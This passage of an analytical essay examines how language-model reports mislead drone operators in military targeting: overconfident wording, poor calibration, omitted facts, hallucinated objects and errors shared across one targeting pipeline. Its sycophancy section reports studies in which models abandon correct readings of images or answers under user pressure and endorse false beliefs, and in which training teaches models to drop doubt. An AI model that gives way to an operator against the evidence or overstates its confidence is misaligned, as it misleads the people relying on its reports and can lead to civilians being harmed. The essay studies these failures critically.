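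Readers make things worse by assuming an answer is confident unless it expresses doubt. The same researchers showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the matter up. People relied on the answer nearly 90 per cent of the time, both when it opened with words such as "I'm certain it's" and when it opened plainly, with words such as "The answer is". With openings such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they chose to look it up about 90 per cent of the time. Dropping the word "confirmed" from the report about the ford would therefore change little, because "Armoured column at the ford" also sounds certain.

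Training probably contributes to the problem. Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, often through a reward model, a program that learns those preferences and scores new answers. Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model and found that it gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, confident ones 0.8 and doubtful ones −1.9. The human choices it learned from showed only a slight bias against doubtful wording. Each choice may have been reasonable, since a firm answer is more useful when it is right, but a model trained on many such choices learns to leave out expressions of doubt.

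Those models are three years old, and current ones are right far more often, but better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight newer models answer questions and rate their confidence in words or numbers. In a separate step, the models chose whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The ratings predicted this choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that answer without extended reasoning, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' internal probabilities. On a set of hard questions, one model rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 more than 98 per cent of the time, yet none of the four got even half the questions right.

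This matters for the apparently more honest report from the ford. If "70%" is just the language model's response to a prompt for a number, it may indicate little more than that the model is fairly likely to stick to its answer. A number from the image-recognition software is more informative if engineers have checked how often vehicles it scored at 70 per cent were armoured. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that miscalibration is especially evident in agents, which repeatedly choose whether to act, gather evidence or seek help. An orchestrator that is overconfident in its interpretation of an order will word its reports too firmly and ask too few questions.

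### Long answers, good reasons and sources

People who can't judge an answer's content look for other signs of quality, such as how fluent, detailed or confident it is. These are sensible clues with human speakers, who usually hesitate or run out of things to say when they know little about a subject, but language models do neither. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), which reflects on long exchanges with Copilot about military uses, says that Copilot's useless answers are hard to detect because they are confidently blended in with the useful ones.

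Steyvers and colleagues tested length separately from confidence. They had models present the same answers in long form (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), in short form (24 to 34 words) or in about nine words with no reasons. Participants were most confident in the long versions and least confident in the nine-word ones. But the long versions made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the nine-word ones.

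An explanation should help more than length alone, since a reader can check its steps. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions and a fictional AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Theta's response | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
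|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| With sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| With both | 76.9% | 20.1% |

The rates for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject right ones, as a good safeguard should. When Theta gave both explanations and sources, most of the protection against wrong answers disappeared, perhaps because a satisfying explanation gave people less reason to check.

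At the river, the camera frame behind the word "armoured" is the equivalent of a source, and it is one tap away. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who were offered sources and ignored them. (People who open sources may be more careful in general, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.) The links were all real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. A blurred thumbnail beside every report could likewise raise an operator's trust, even if the operator never enlarges it.

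The most worrying result is that people accepted wrong answers 83 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70 per cent of the time when it contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes about half. The contradictions helped some people reject wrong answers, so a model that writes more coherently makes its remaining errors harder to spot.

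### Reports the operator hears

Operators will hear many of these reports instead of reading them. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that responded either in text or in text with speech. Those who also heard the answers rated the information as more accurate. Researchers at the University of Tübingen presented people with the most common symptoms of appendicitis, then stated that about 80 per cent of patients don't have the typical symptoms. People noticed contradictions and misinformation like this less often when listening than when reading.

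The Tübingen researchers give two reasons. A humanlike voice makes the exchange feel like a conversation, in which people normally assume that what they are told is true. Speech is also harder to process, because a listener can't go back over a sentence. Together with Theta's self-contradictions, this suggests that voice reports weaken one of the few clues that had helped people catch wrong answers. The evidence is indirect, because neither experiment is known to have measured how often people acted on a false statement. Still, showing each spoken report as text is a simple precaution that lets an operator reread it if there is time.

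First-person wording may strengthen whatever a system expresses, including doubt. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, it raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, though only in one of the contexts tested. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person doubt reduced overreliance more than impersonal doubt did. A designer could therefore use "I'm not sure these are armoured" but avoid "I'm sure". However, people who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers). A company whose product uses such wording could lose a contract to a competitor whose product does not, even if its own users make fewer mistakes.

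### Two reports from the ford

The report "Armoured column confirmed at the ford" leaves out how many vehicles there are, when the sensor saw them and who or what confirmed them, so the operator has nothing in it to question. Each part of the report "three vehicles, 70% likely armoured, last seen four minutes ago" suggests something to do. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour travels 2.4 kilometres in four minutes, so the operator should first ask for a new sighting. The 30 per cent chance that the vehicles are not armoured is a reason to send a drone closer.

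A figure of 70 per cent for a group of three vehicles is ambiguous. If each vehicle independently has a 70 per cent chance of being armoured, the chance that all three are is only about 34 per cent. If the vehicles are identical and the software is unsure which model they are, they are probably all armoured or all not, and 70 per cent applies to the group. An operator can't tell which is meant, so the software should give a figure for each vehicle or say that they look alike. Whether the vehicles are armoured also doesn't decide whether an attack is lawful, since an armoured ambulance would correctly raise the percentage.

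Armies used fixed report formats long before language models existed. American soldiers learn to report a sighting under six headings: size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. A system that had to fill in all six could not have produced the first report, which lacks a number and a time. NATO's scale for grading intelligence reserves "confirmed" for information that other independent sources support, and software could enforce this by blocking the word unless a second sensor or a person agreed. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Rules like these give words fixed meanings without requiring the language model to estimate its own reliability. But a completed form can still contain confident errors, and none of the six headings covers uncertainty, so someone would have to add one that does.

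Stating a probability has not been proven to help people decide. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with a language model's help. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the most uncertain words. Accuracy was 66 per cent without a measure of uncertainty and 62 to 65 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

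Some of the displays had unwanted effects. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, 73 per cent of the time compared with 67. People who saw scores for each step checked less, following links on 32 per cent of questions instead of 56. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step display was clear enough for people to judge reliability without following links. If so, they were using the model's uncertainty scores instead of evidence.

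This is evidence against the scores that developers can easily produce today, but not against good ones. The researchers obtained the overall score and the step scores by prompting the model, and deliberately didn't select for quality because they wanted to reproduce current practice. Steyvers and colleagues found a more hopeful result when they kept only the responses in which "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" matched the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities. Participants' estimates then became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

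The participants' own answers didn't improve, however. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but had no better answer. An operator at the river can also get another look or hold fire, which the participants could not do. Wording that expresses doubt is useful there only if the system makes both options easy.

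### Does it keep working with practice?

Zhou and colleagues ran the best test of the effect of practice among these experiments. Groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a game about obscure capital cities with an AI called Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for choosing to look the answer up. After every round they found out whether they had chosen well.

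When Marvin's confidence always matched the truth, players chose correctly in 97 per cent of rounds and were almost perfect after about 20. For a second group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and its confidence matched the truth from then on. These players chose correctly in 76 per cent of the early rounds and only 86 per cent of the later ones. They also began to rely slightly more on doubtful answers, although every doubtful answer was still wrong. For a third group, Marvin expressed doubt about five right answers. These players did worse at first, at 66 per cent, but recovered to 98 per cent. Unjustified confidence thus harmed players' choices for longer than unjustified doubt did, at least over 50 rounds.

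So people can learn how far to trust a machine's wording, but the game made this easy. "Certain" always meant right in the first version, and feedback was immediate. At the river, "confirmed" would be right only most of the time, and an operator might never find out what a drone had hit. To judge reliably whether "confirmed" is right 95 per cent or 80 per cent of the time, an operator would need to learn the outcome of about 50 such reports. Choosing 80 per cent if more than five of the 50 were wrong, and 95 per cent otherwise, would give the correct answer about 95 per cent of the time in either case.

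Fifty rounds also take much less time than a night's work. A fixed format lets operators find each item in the same place, but the warning experiments suggest that people pay less attention to anything they see repeatedly in the same form. If every report includes a percentage between 65 and 75, operators will probably stop noticing it. The system could display routine values in small type and read aloud only those that should change the decision, such as the age of a sighting when it is more than two minutes old.

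Nearly all the participants in these wording experiments were civilians, mostly American, who answered trivia or medical questions online for a few dollars, and their mistakes hurt no one. A soldier has far more reason to check an answer, but much less time than the roughly two minutes participants spent on each question in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. The first difference should reduce overreliance and the second should increase it, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a command post.

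The West Point cadets were closer to real operators, since they had military training and only 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They were also more sceptical of AI. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. Kahn and colleagues varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was extensively tested or still in training, but not how fluently or confidently it spoke. Despite their training and scepticism, the cadets preferred the adviser described as tested. That would usually be sensible, but the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

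Trainers could give operators the feedback that combat doesn't. They could play back recorded reports with known outcomes, have operators choose whether to accept each one or look again, and immediately tell them whether the report was correct. Operators could get through 50 reports in an hour. An update to the language model could change how often "confirmed" is true, so operators would have to repeat the exercise after every update.

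## Relying on the model's description of the battlespace

Operators can learn from practice with recorded reports how often "confirmed" turns out to be true, but not what a report leaves out, because a missing fact has no wording to judge. The knowledge condition for control can therefore fail when an accurate report omits the fact that would have made the operator refuse.

### From sensor to sentence

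Software turns pictures into a report in roughly four steps. In detection, a program scans each camera frame, scores anything that resembles a vehicle, a person or another object it can recognize, and keeps the detections that score above a threshold. Fusion combines detections from different drones and moments into tracks, so that a carrier in view of two cameras counts once. Selection picks the tracks worth reporting. In the summary step, a language model describes them in words.

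| Step | What it can invent | What it can drop | What it can make look more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A troop carrier where there is a tractor | People under trees, whose score is below the threshold | A score of 0.71 becomes the label "armoured vehicle" |
| Fusion | A second carrier, if two sightings of the same one fail to match | An ambulance driving close behind a carrier, if the two become one track | Two drones that make the same mistake count as two sources |
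| Selection | An apparent convoy, if the report leaves out the traffic between three vehicles | Tractors and people on foot, because the order mentioned only armour | Sightings that fit the order appear without those that don't |
| Summary | A detail that often goes with such scenes, such as an escort | The age of a sighting, or the ground that no camera covered | "Probably armoured" becomes "armoured" |

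Information lost at an early step cannot be recovered later. If the people under the trees score 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, they never become a track, and the operator cannot find them by questioning the language model. Small losses also add up. If each of four steps passes on 95 per cent of the important facts it receives, only about 81 per cent reach the operator.

Combining reports from several sensors can increase confidence in an identification without adding evidence. Suppose two drones each misidentify a vehicle 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4 per cent of the time. If they run the same software and it makes the same mistake from both angles, the second drone adds no evidence and both will be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

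The summary step can also add detail that the picture doesn't support. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of errors in image descriptions, counts text as a hallucination if it is "more specific than it should be" given the image. By that test, "armoured column" is a hallucination when the picture shows three blurred vehicles, even if they later prove to be armoured.

### Why armies want summaries anyway

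Six drones filming the river from nine in the evening until six in the morning produce 54 hours of video. An operator who did nothing but watch one screen all night would see a sixth of it. Without a summary, most of this footage would go unexamined. Marine Corps officials made a similar argument for a new AI reporting tool, saying the corps was "data-rich but information-poor" and the tool would fix this (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*).

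Summaries can also save time without much harm. *SUMMAC* (Mani, Klein and House, 2002), an American government evaluation, found that summaries as short as 17 per cent of the original news articles nearly doubled the speed at which people judged whether an article was relevant to a given subject, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But that judgement is easier than deciding whether to attack, where a single detail can change the answer.

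The Marines' tool is part of the Maven Smart System, the main American software for gathering battlefield data in one place. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and its main industry partner is the data company Palantir, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Every American combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 users by September. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* lists Maven's inputs in the Iran war as satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and more than 150 other feeds.

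Maven's users reportedly work with a database of objects and the links between them, and no longer interpret the raw feeds. Blaze Media describes language-model assistants that let users query this database in ordinary language, for example by asking for every detection of a certain kind. NATO bought its own version in 2025, also with language models. A NATO vice admiral told Janes that users need to be careful about "pouring data in and pulling data out". Freestone reports that in Ukraine, Palantir supplied a phone app in which soldiers type questions and a language model selects the information they receive.

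Much less is publicly known about whether these users can trace an answer to the image it is based on, and how often they do. Freestone would let language models write summaries, which is reasonable for supply regulations, but not for a report that an operator relies on to approve a strike.

### Objects that aren't there

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can describe an image directly, without producing a list of detections to compare with the description. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (Basak, De and Desarkar, 2026) examines model-written captions of drone photographs. About 7 per cent of the objects mentioned in the captions were not in the pictures. Because a caption mentions many objects, about 48 per cent of the captions contained at least one invented object. The captions come from a collection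 built for studying such errors, so everyday rates may be lower.

The team trained a small model to detect invented details and used another model to correct them. This reduced the share of faulty captions to about 20 per cent, but some corrections left things out. When one caption called an auto-rickshaw a car, models given the photograph changed the word, while those given only the text deleted it, so the description no longer mentioned the vehicle. A filter of this kind at the river could remove a false statement about an ambulance without replacing it with a correct one.

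Vision-language models make similar mistakes with satellite and aircraft images. In *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts judged the answers of seven models, and the share free of hallucination ranged from 36 to 69 per cent. The models were fairly small, several are now old, and some questions were deliberately misleading, such as where a ship is in a picture without one. Operators will ask such questions by accident. "What is at the ford?" is safer than "Where are the tanks?", which assumes that there are tanks.

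One model in that study mistook a black-and-white photograph for a colour one and then described farmland as ten buildings. Night cameras also produce grey images, though they record heat instead of light, so a model for the river would need testing on images from the camera used there.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, give examples of both invention and omission. A model described a swing that wasn't there in one case and failed to notice vehicles entering a car park in another. Anyone who checked the first answer against the picture would find no swing, but an answer that doesn't mention the vehicles gives nobody a reason to look for them.

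### Facts that are missing

An operator can find a false statement in a report by checking each statement against what it describes, so a report with five statements needs at most five checks. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission "leaves no output span to inspect", so the operator has to search the source to find one. If the report covers ten minutes of footage from each of six cameras, that means an hour of video. Rereading the report doesn't help, because "Two armoured vehicles approaching the ford" is true whether or not there is an ambulance behind them.

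The best figures on omissions come from hospitals, where language models summarise patients' records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented information or other errors 5 times. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at once, which explains some of the omissions. But in other cases the missing fact was in a note the model had summarised. The true difference may be larger, since physicians notice invented information more easily than missing information.

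Newer models still omit things. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used a program to list likely omissions. Two doctors reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each stay, and at least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of these per stay as clinically meaningful. Since the doctors checked only ten per stay, there may have been more.

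People also leave things out of summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's version in 25 of 70 cases, partly because some of the clinicians' summaries lacked detail and one had a serious gap. A tired lieutenant summarising six video feeds would miss things, so it is fairer to compare the model's description with the lieutenant's than with a complete record.

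The kind of detail a model omits matters as much as how often it omits details. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists normal findings among the details that AI-written medical notes omit most often. The military equivalent is "Drone 4 searched the barn and found nobody." If the model omits such sentences, a report that doesn't mention the barn could mean either that a drone found it empty or that no drone searched it.

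Leaving out a qualification can also make a true statement false, as when a model shortens "No movement on the east bank between two and three" to "The east bank is quiet." Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), compared AI and human summaries of science and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI ones. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. The study covered almost 5,000 summaries from ten models, with inaccurate conclusions in up to 73 per cent of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Battlefield reports are shorter and simpler than scientific papers, so the rate may be lower for them, but the newer models' results are a reason to test each new model instead of assuming that it has improved.

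Automatic checks for omissions exist but are still weak. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the existing summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably left that fact out. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at distinguishing summaries that omitted a fact from those that included it, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler version scored only about 0.6 after the team allowed for the effect of rewording alone. Somebody also has to choose which fact to test, so the method could work for a question like "Are there people near the ford?" but not for a danger that nobody foresaw.

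The hospital program avoids this by learning from thousands of old summaries which facts clinicians consider worth including. An army could train a similar program on past reports, but the program would also learn to leave out whatever the army's officers used to ignore.

### "No civilians observed"

Suppose the operator has authorised attacks on tanks inside a marked one-kilometre square beside the ford. A report reads "No civilians observed", and the camera has covered 60 per cent of the square. The operator can conclude only that the software reported no civilians in that 60 per cent while the camera was on it. Civilians may still be there, because the software can miss people in view and others may have arrived since. The report contains no information about the remaining 40 per cent.

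The report is still worth something. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that a family is somewhere in the square, and *d* the chance that the search would find them if they were. If the search finds nobody, the chance that they are there becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose *p* is 20 per cent and the software recognises people in view 80 per cent of the time. If the family is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, *d* is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, and the chance that they are there falls from 20 to about 12 per cent. If the camera had covered the whole square, the chance would have fallen to about 5 per cent.

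But frightened people don't spread out evenly. They go into barns and under trees, where a camera can't see them. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a family in the square is in the part the camera missed, *d* is only 16 per cent and the risk falls from 20 to 17 per cent. The operator has learned almost nothing, although the report is worded the same.

The percentage of the square covered is also the wrong figure for deciding on a strike. Under the limited order, the drones had to hold fire if anyone was within 150 metres of the target. A circle of that radius covers about 7 per cent of the square, so a camera that has covered 60 per cent may have seen all of the circle or none of it. A more useful report would be "Nobody detected within 150 metres of the ford at 02:58. Barn interior not visible." It is longer, but the operator can see from it what to ask for next.

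### What readers of summaries lose

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection, which means anticipating what will happen next. A summary gives its reader someone else's comprehension of a scene and leaves out most of what could be perceived in it. For example, "Armoured vehicles halted short of the ford" is already an interpretation. Someone watching the video might have seen the rear doors open and soldiers lift out stretchers, and would expect something different to happen next. A reader can't correct the interpretation because the sentence leaves out the details that contradict it.

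A small feasibility study of intelligence analysts fits this account, though it is weak evidence. In *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories*, Evans, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that analysts recalled more details from full texts, and more often used summaries in broad statements about several documents. An operator would need such details when something unexpected happens.

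A German experiment was more favourable to AI. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers half an hour to answer questions about a poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. Fourteen had a tool with AI search and summaries, and fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experienced analysts. AI help can therefore improve comprehension under time pressure, presumably because people without it don't get through the material.

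The advantage was clear on short factual questions, but not on those that needed an argument or had ambiguous answers. Two questions were traps. One asked which other nations took part in an American air strike, when none had. The AI search gave a wrong answer both times, because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. An operator who asks "Which vehicles near the ford are hostile?" risks the same thing. The tool did always give references to the full text, so the soldiers could at least check. (One of the four researchers worked for an AI company.)

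Summaries also hide where information came from. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that rewriting by AI "washes away signals about who the author is". At the river, a scout's nervous "they might be ambulances" and a detector's label could both appear in the same even tone, and the operator would have no reason to treat them differently. Naming the source of each sentence would prevent this and add only a few words.

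### One system that describes, proposes and reports

Suppose the detector mistakes a tractor for a troop carrier. The system reports an armoured vehicle at the ford and proposes an attack on it. The operator checks the proposal against the report and the order, finds no discrepancy, and approves it. A drone hits the tractor, and the system reports an armoured vehicle destroyed. The system's three messages are consistent with each other, but all of them misidentify the tractor as an armoured vehicle.

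In this case, the operator can check only whether the system's proposal matches its own description of the target. Suppose that, of the 20 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 15 began in detection and 5 in planning, where the software proposed to attack a different vehicle from the one it had described. An operator who compared every proposal with its description without making a mistake would catch all 5 planning errors, so the comparison is worth making. But the operator would miss the 15 detection errors, however carefully they read the same text.

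If the only record of what the drones hit is the final report from the software that chose the targets, that report will list the 15 errors as successes. The commander then sees an excellent record and has grounds to trust the system more.

Human headquarters can make the same mistake when everyone works from one wrong map, but with systems like Maven, more functions share the same software. Küsters and Conradie say Maven helps identify targets and also routes them through the chain of command for approval. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. This surely saves users a lot of trouble, and the sensors feeding Maven remain separate. But when two of the older systems disagreed about a vehicle, their users had a warning that one was wrong, and merging the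 systems can remove that warning.

The operator who approved the attack on the tractor was in the loop throughout, so calling the operator a "human in the loop" does not address this problem. DiNapoli, an American military lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the phrase does not specify how good a person's involvement must be.

### Evidence from outside the text

The simplest remedy is to link each statement to the image it is based on. Kahl and colleagues suggest that physicians may need similar access to the original notes. *Your saved summary is an index, not evidence*, a note on computer memory systems, cites a small experiment in which eight physicians did no worse with a summary beside the full record than with the record alone. The physicians still used the full record, so the experiment doesn't show that a summary could replace it.

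Links to the source imagery mainly help the operator catch false statements. A link from "two armoured vehicles" opens a picture that the software selected, and if the picture is cropped to the vehicles, it would leave out an ambulance 50 metres behind them. The link should therefore open the full video frame and the minute of video around it. The operator might then notice something the report left out, but only if it is near something the report mentioned.

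An operator can check the model's description against a separate sensor, provided that the sensor's data also arrives by a separate route. A second drone with the same detector might repeat the first one's mistake about the tractor, but a soldier on the bank with binoculars, or a radar with its own software, probably wouldn't. Maps can help too. *Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing* (2025), research funded by the US Air Force, reduced the rate of hallucinations in descriptions of satellite images by adding maps as a second source. An up-to-date map would show that the "warehouse" beside the ford is a school, but not that families moved into a barn last night. After a strike, too, a different sensor and a different person should assess what the drone hit.

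Neither remedy shows the operator where nobody has looked. The system could do this by shading the map according to when a camera last had a clear view of each patch of ground, leaving unseen ground dark. The software can calculate this from each drone's position, its camera's direction and the shape of the terrain, without using a language model. Because the barn is dark on the map, the operator has grounds to hold fire even without having spotted anyone. The map can't reveal people whom the detector missed in plain view, so it must not present ground as clear of people just because a camera has seen it. Some part of the map will be dark all night, so operators may stop noticing dark areas unless the system also shows the coverage of the 150-metre circle whenever it proposes an attack.

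A drone that searches a strip 100 metres wide at 10 metres per second would need nearly seven minutes to cover the dark 40 per cent of the square, but only about 70 seconds to cover the whole circle around the ford. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres per hour travels 700 metres in 70 seconds, so the operator should order the search when the vehicles are first sighted rather than wait for the prompt to attack.

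## Systems that agree with the operator

Sending a drone for a closer look helps only if the system keeps reporting what the pictures show, even when the operator disagrees. Suppose the pictures show a tractor at the ford and the system reports a tractor. The operator, who has been expecting tanks all night, replies that it is a tank. A language model may then change its report, although the pictures have not changed.

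Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The word originally described calculated insincerity for personal gain, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). A model can be sycophantic without this human motive if its training makes agreement more likely than contradiction.

Obeying an operator is different from agreeing with one. An operator has authority over what the drones do, but not over what the picture shows. If the operator mistakes a tractor for a tank, a system can carry out a lawful order and still report the mistake: "Moving a drone to the ford. The vehicle there looks like a tractor." A system can also be sycophantic without obeying, if it agrees that the tractor is a tank but refuses an order to fire because the vehicle is inside the no-go area.

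Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that sycophantic systems would reinforce officers' existing biases in the short term and lead whole organisations to trust the systems too much in the long term. The Asser Institute's 2025 summary of the paper gives the example of a system that tells an officer an objective is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. According to the South China Morning Post, the Chinese military's newspaper has called AI sycophancy a "severe threat".

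No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in weapon tasking. Kwik's paper is theoretical, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models in a simulated military crisis, notes that few benchmarks cover military decisions. Defense One (2026) reported that an Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The measurements below therefore come from quizzes, arithmetic and arguments about everyday facts.

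### Why models learn to agree

The training that teaches models to leave out expressions of doubt can also teach them to agree. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants in 2023 and traced it partly to people favouring agreement when they chose between answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's replies 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would unintentionally make it more likely to agree.

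Training on human approval explains only part of this tendency to agree. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer if somebody in the prompt endorsed it, and they shifted further for a professor than for a stranger who was usually wrong. But they mostly kept their own answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Versions with further training gave way more often, including those that had so far learned only from example conversations. In one family of models, later training on preferences reduced the problem. An army therefore can't infer a model's behaviour from how its developer trained it, and has to test each version.

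### How often models give way

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a polite but stubborn user who believes something false. This simulated user argued with four commercial models about 100 false beliefs, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, in conversations of up to 25 turns. The commercial models endorsed the false belief in 25 to 51 per cent of cases within five turns, and in 65 to 97 per cent within 25 turns. (These figures include a few cases in which the model never stated the right answer.) The five-turn figures matter more here because no operator will argue for 25 turns while a vehicle approaches. The simulated user also adapted each objection to the model's last reply. When the team used a fixed script instead, one model gave way within five turns in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent when the objections were adapted.

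Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on several rules against sycophancy. The rule every model broke most often was to resist pressure, in 54 to 178 of about 390 samples depending on the model. Adding an instruction to be factual cut the most severe failures from 81 to 1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 31 to 0 for Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone building an orchestrator should include such an instruction, since it takes almost no effort to add.

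A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake rather than giving in. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, distinguished the two using arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem, and then usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any new working, and abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would understate the difference between the two models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that when a user objected, two small models dropped right answers about 42 per cent of the time but corrected wrong ones only 12.5 to 14 per cent of the time.

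Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?*, found that vision-language models agreed with users even when an image plainly showed the users were wrong. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes models that read the evidence in an image correctly and then abandon it under pressure, which is the failure closest to the one at the ford. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, Papon and colleagues, 2026), users disputed models' moral judgements about images without offering new evidence. Commercial models gave way in 7 to 16 per cent of cases on average and open ones in 34 to 43 per cent. The gap matters for weapons because a system that has to run offline may need one of the smaller open models.

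The effect of sycophancy on people's confidence is less clear. Earlier studies found that sycophantic models make people more confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a rule while talking to a chatbot, predicted the same effect for a chatbot with its default settings. But in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, after discussing a question with any of four versions of an AI. The sycophantic versions did not raise confidence significantly more than the others, although people rated the objective version as less respectful. Talking a decision over with a machine may therefore make an operator more confident in it, even if the machine isn't especially agreeable.

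### How crews check each other

Pilots have long known that a second opinion is of little use if the person giving it defers to the first. In 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife while a Pan Am airliner was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain answered firmly that it was, and nobody questioned him further. The aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

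After this and similar accidents, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. A first officer learns to state the problem, propose a remedy and repeat the challenge if the captain doesn't respond. Some airlines add a two-challenge rule, under which the other pilot takes control if the one flying fails to respond properly to two challenges. In a 2006 review, Eduardo Salas and colleagues found better evidence that the training changes crews' behaviour than that it prevents accidents, which are too rare to provide much evidence.

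Soldiers have a stronger but narrower duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier who carries out such an order can't escape responsibility by blaming the superior who gave it. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the people he was trying to save.

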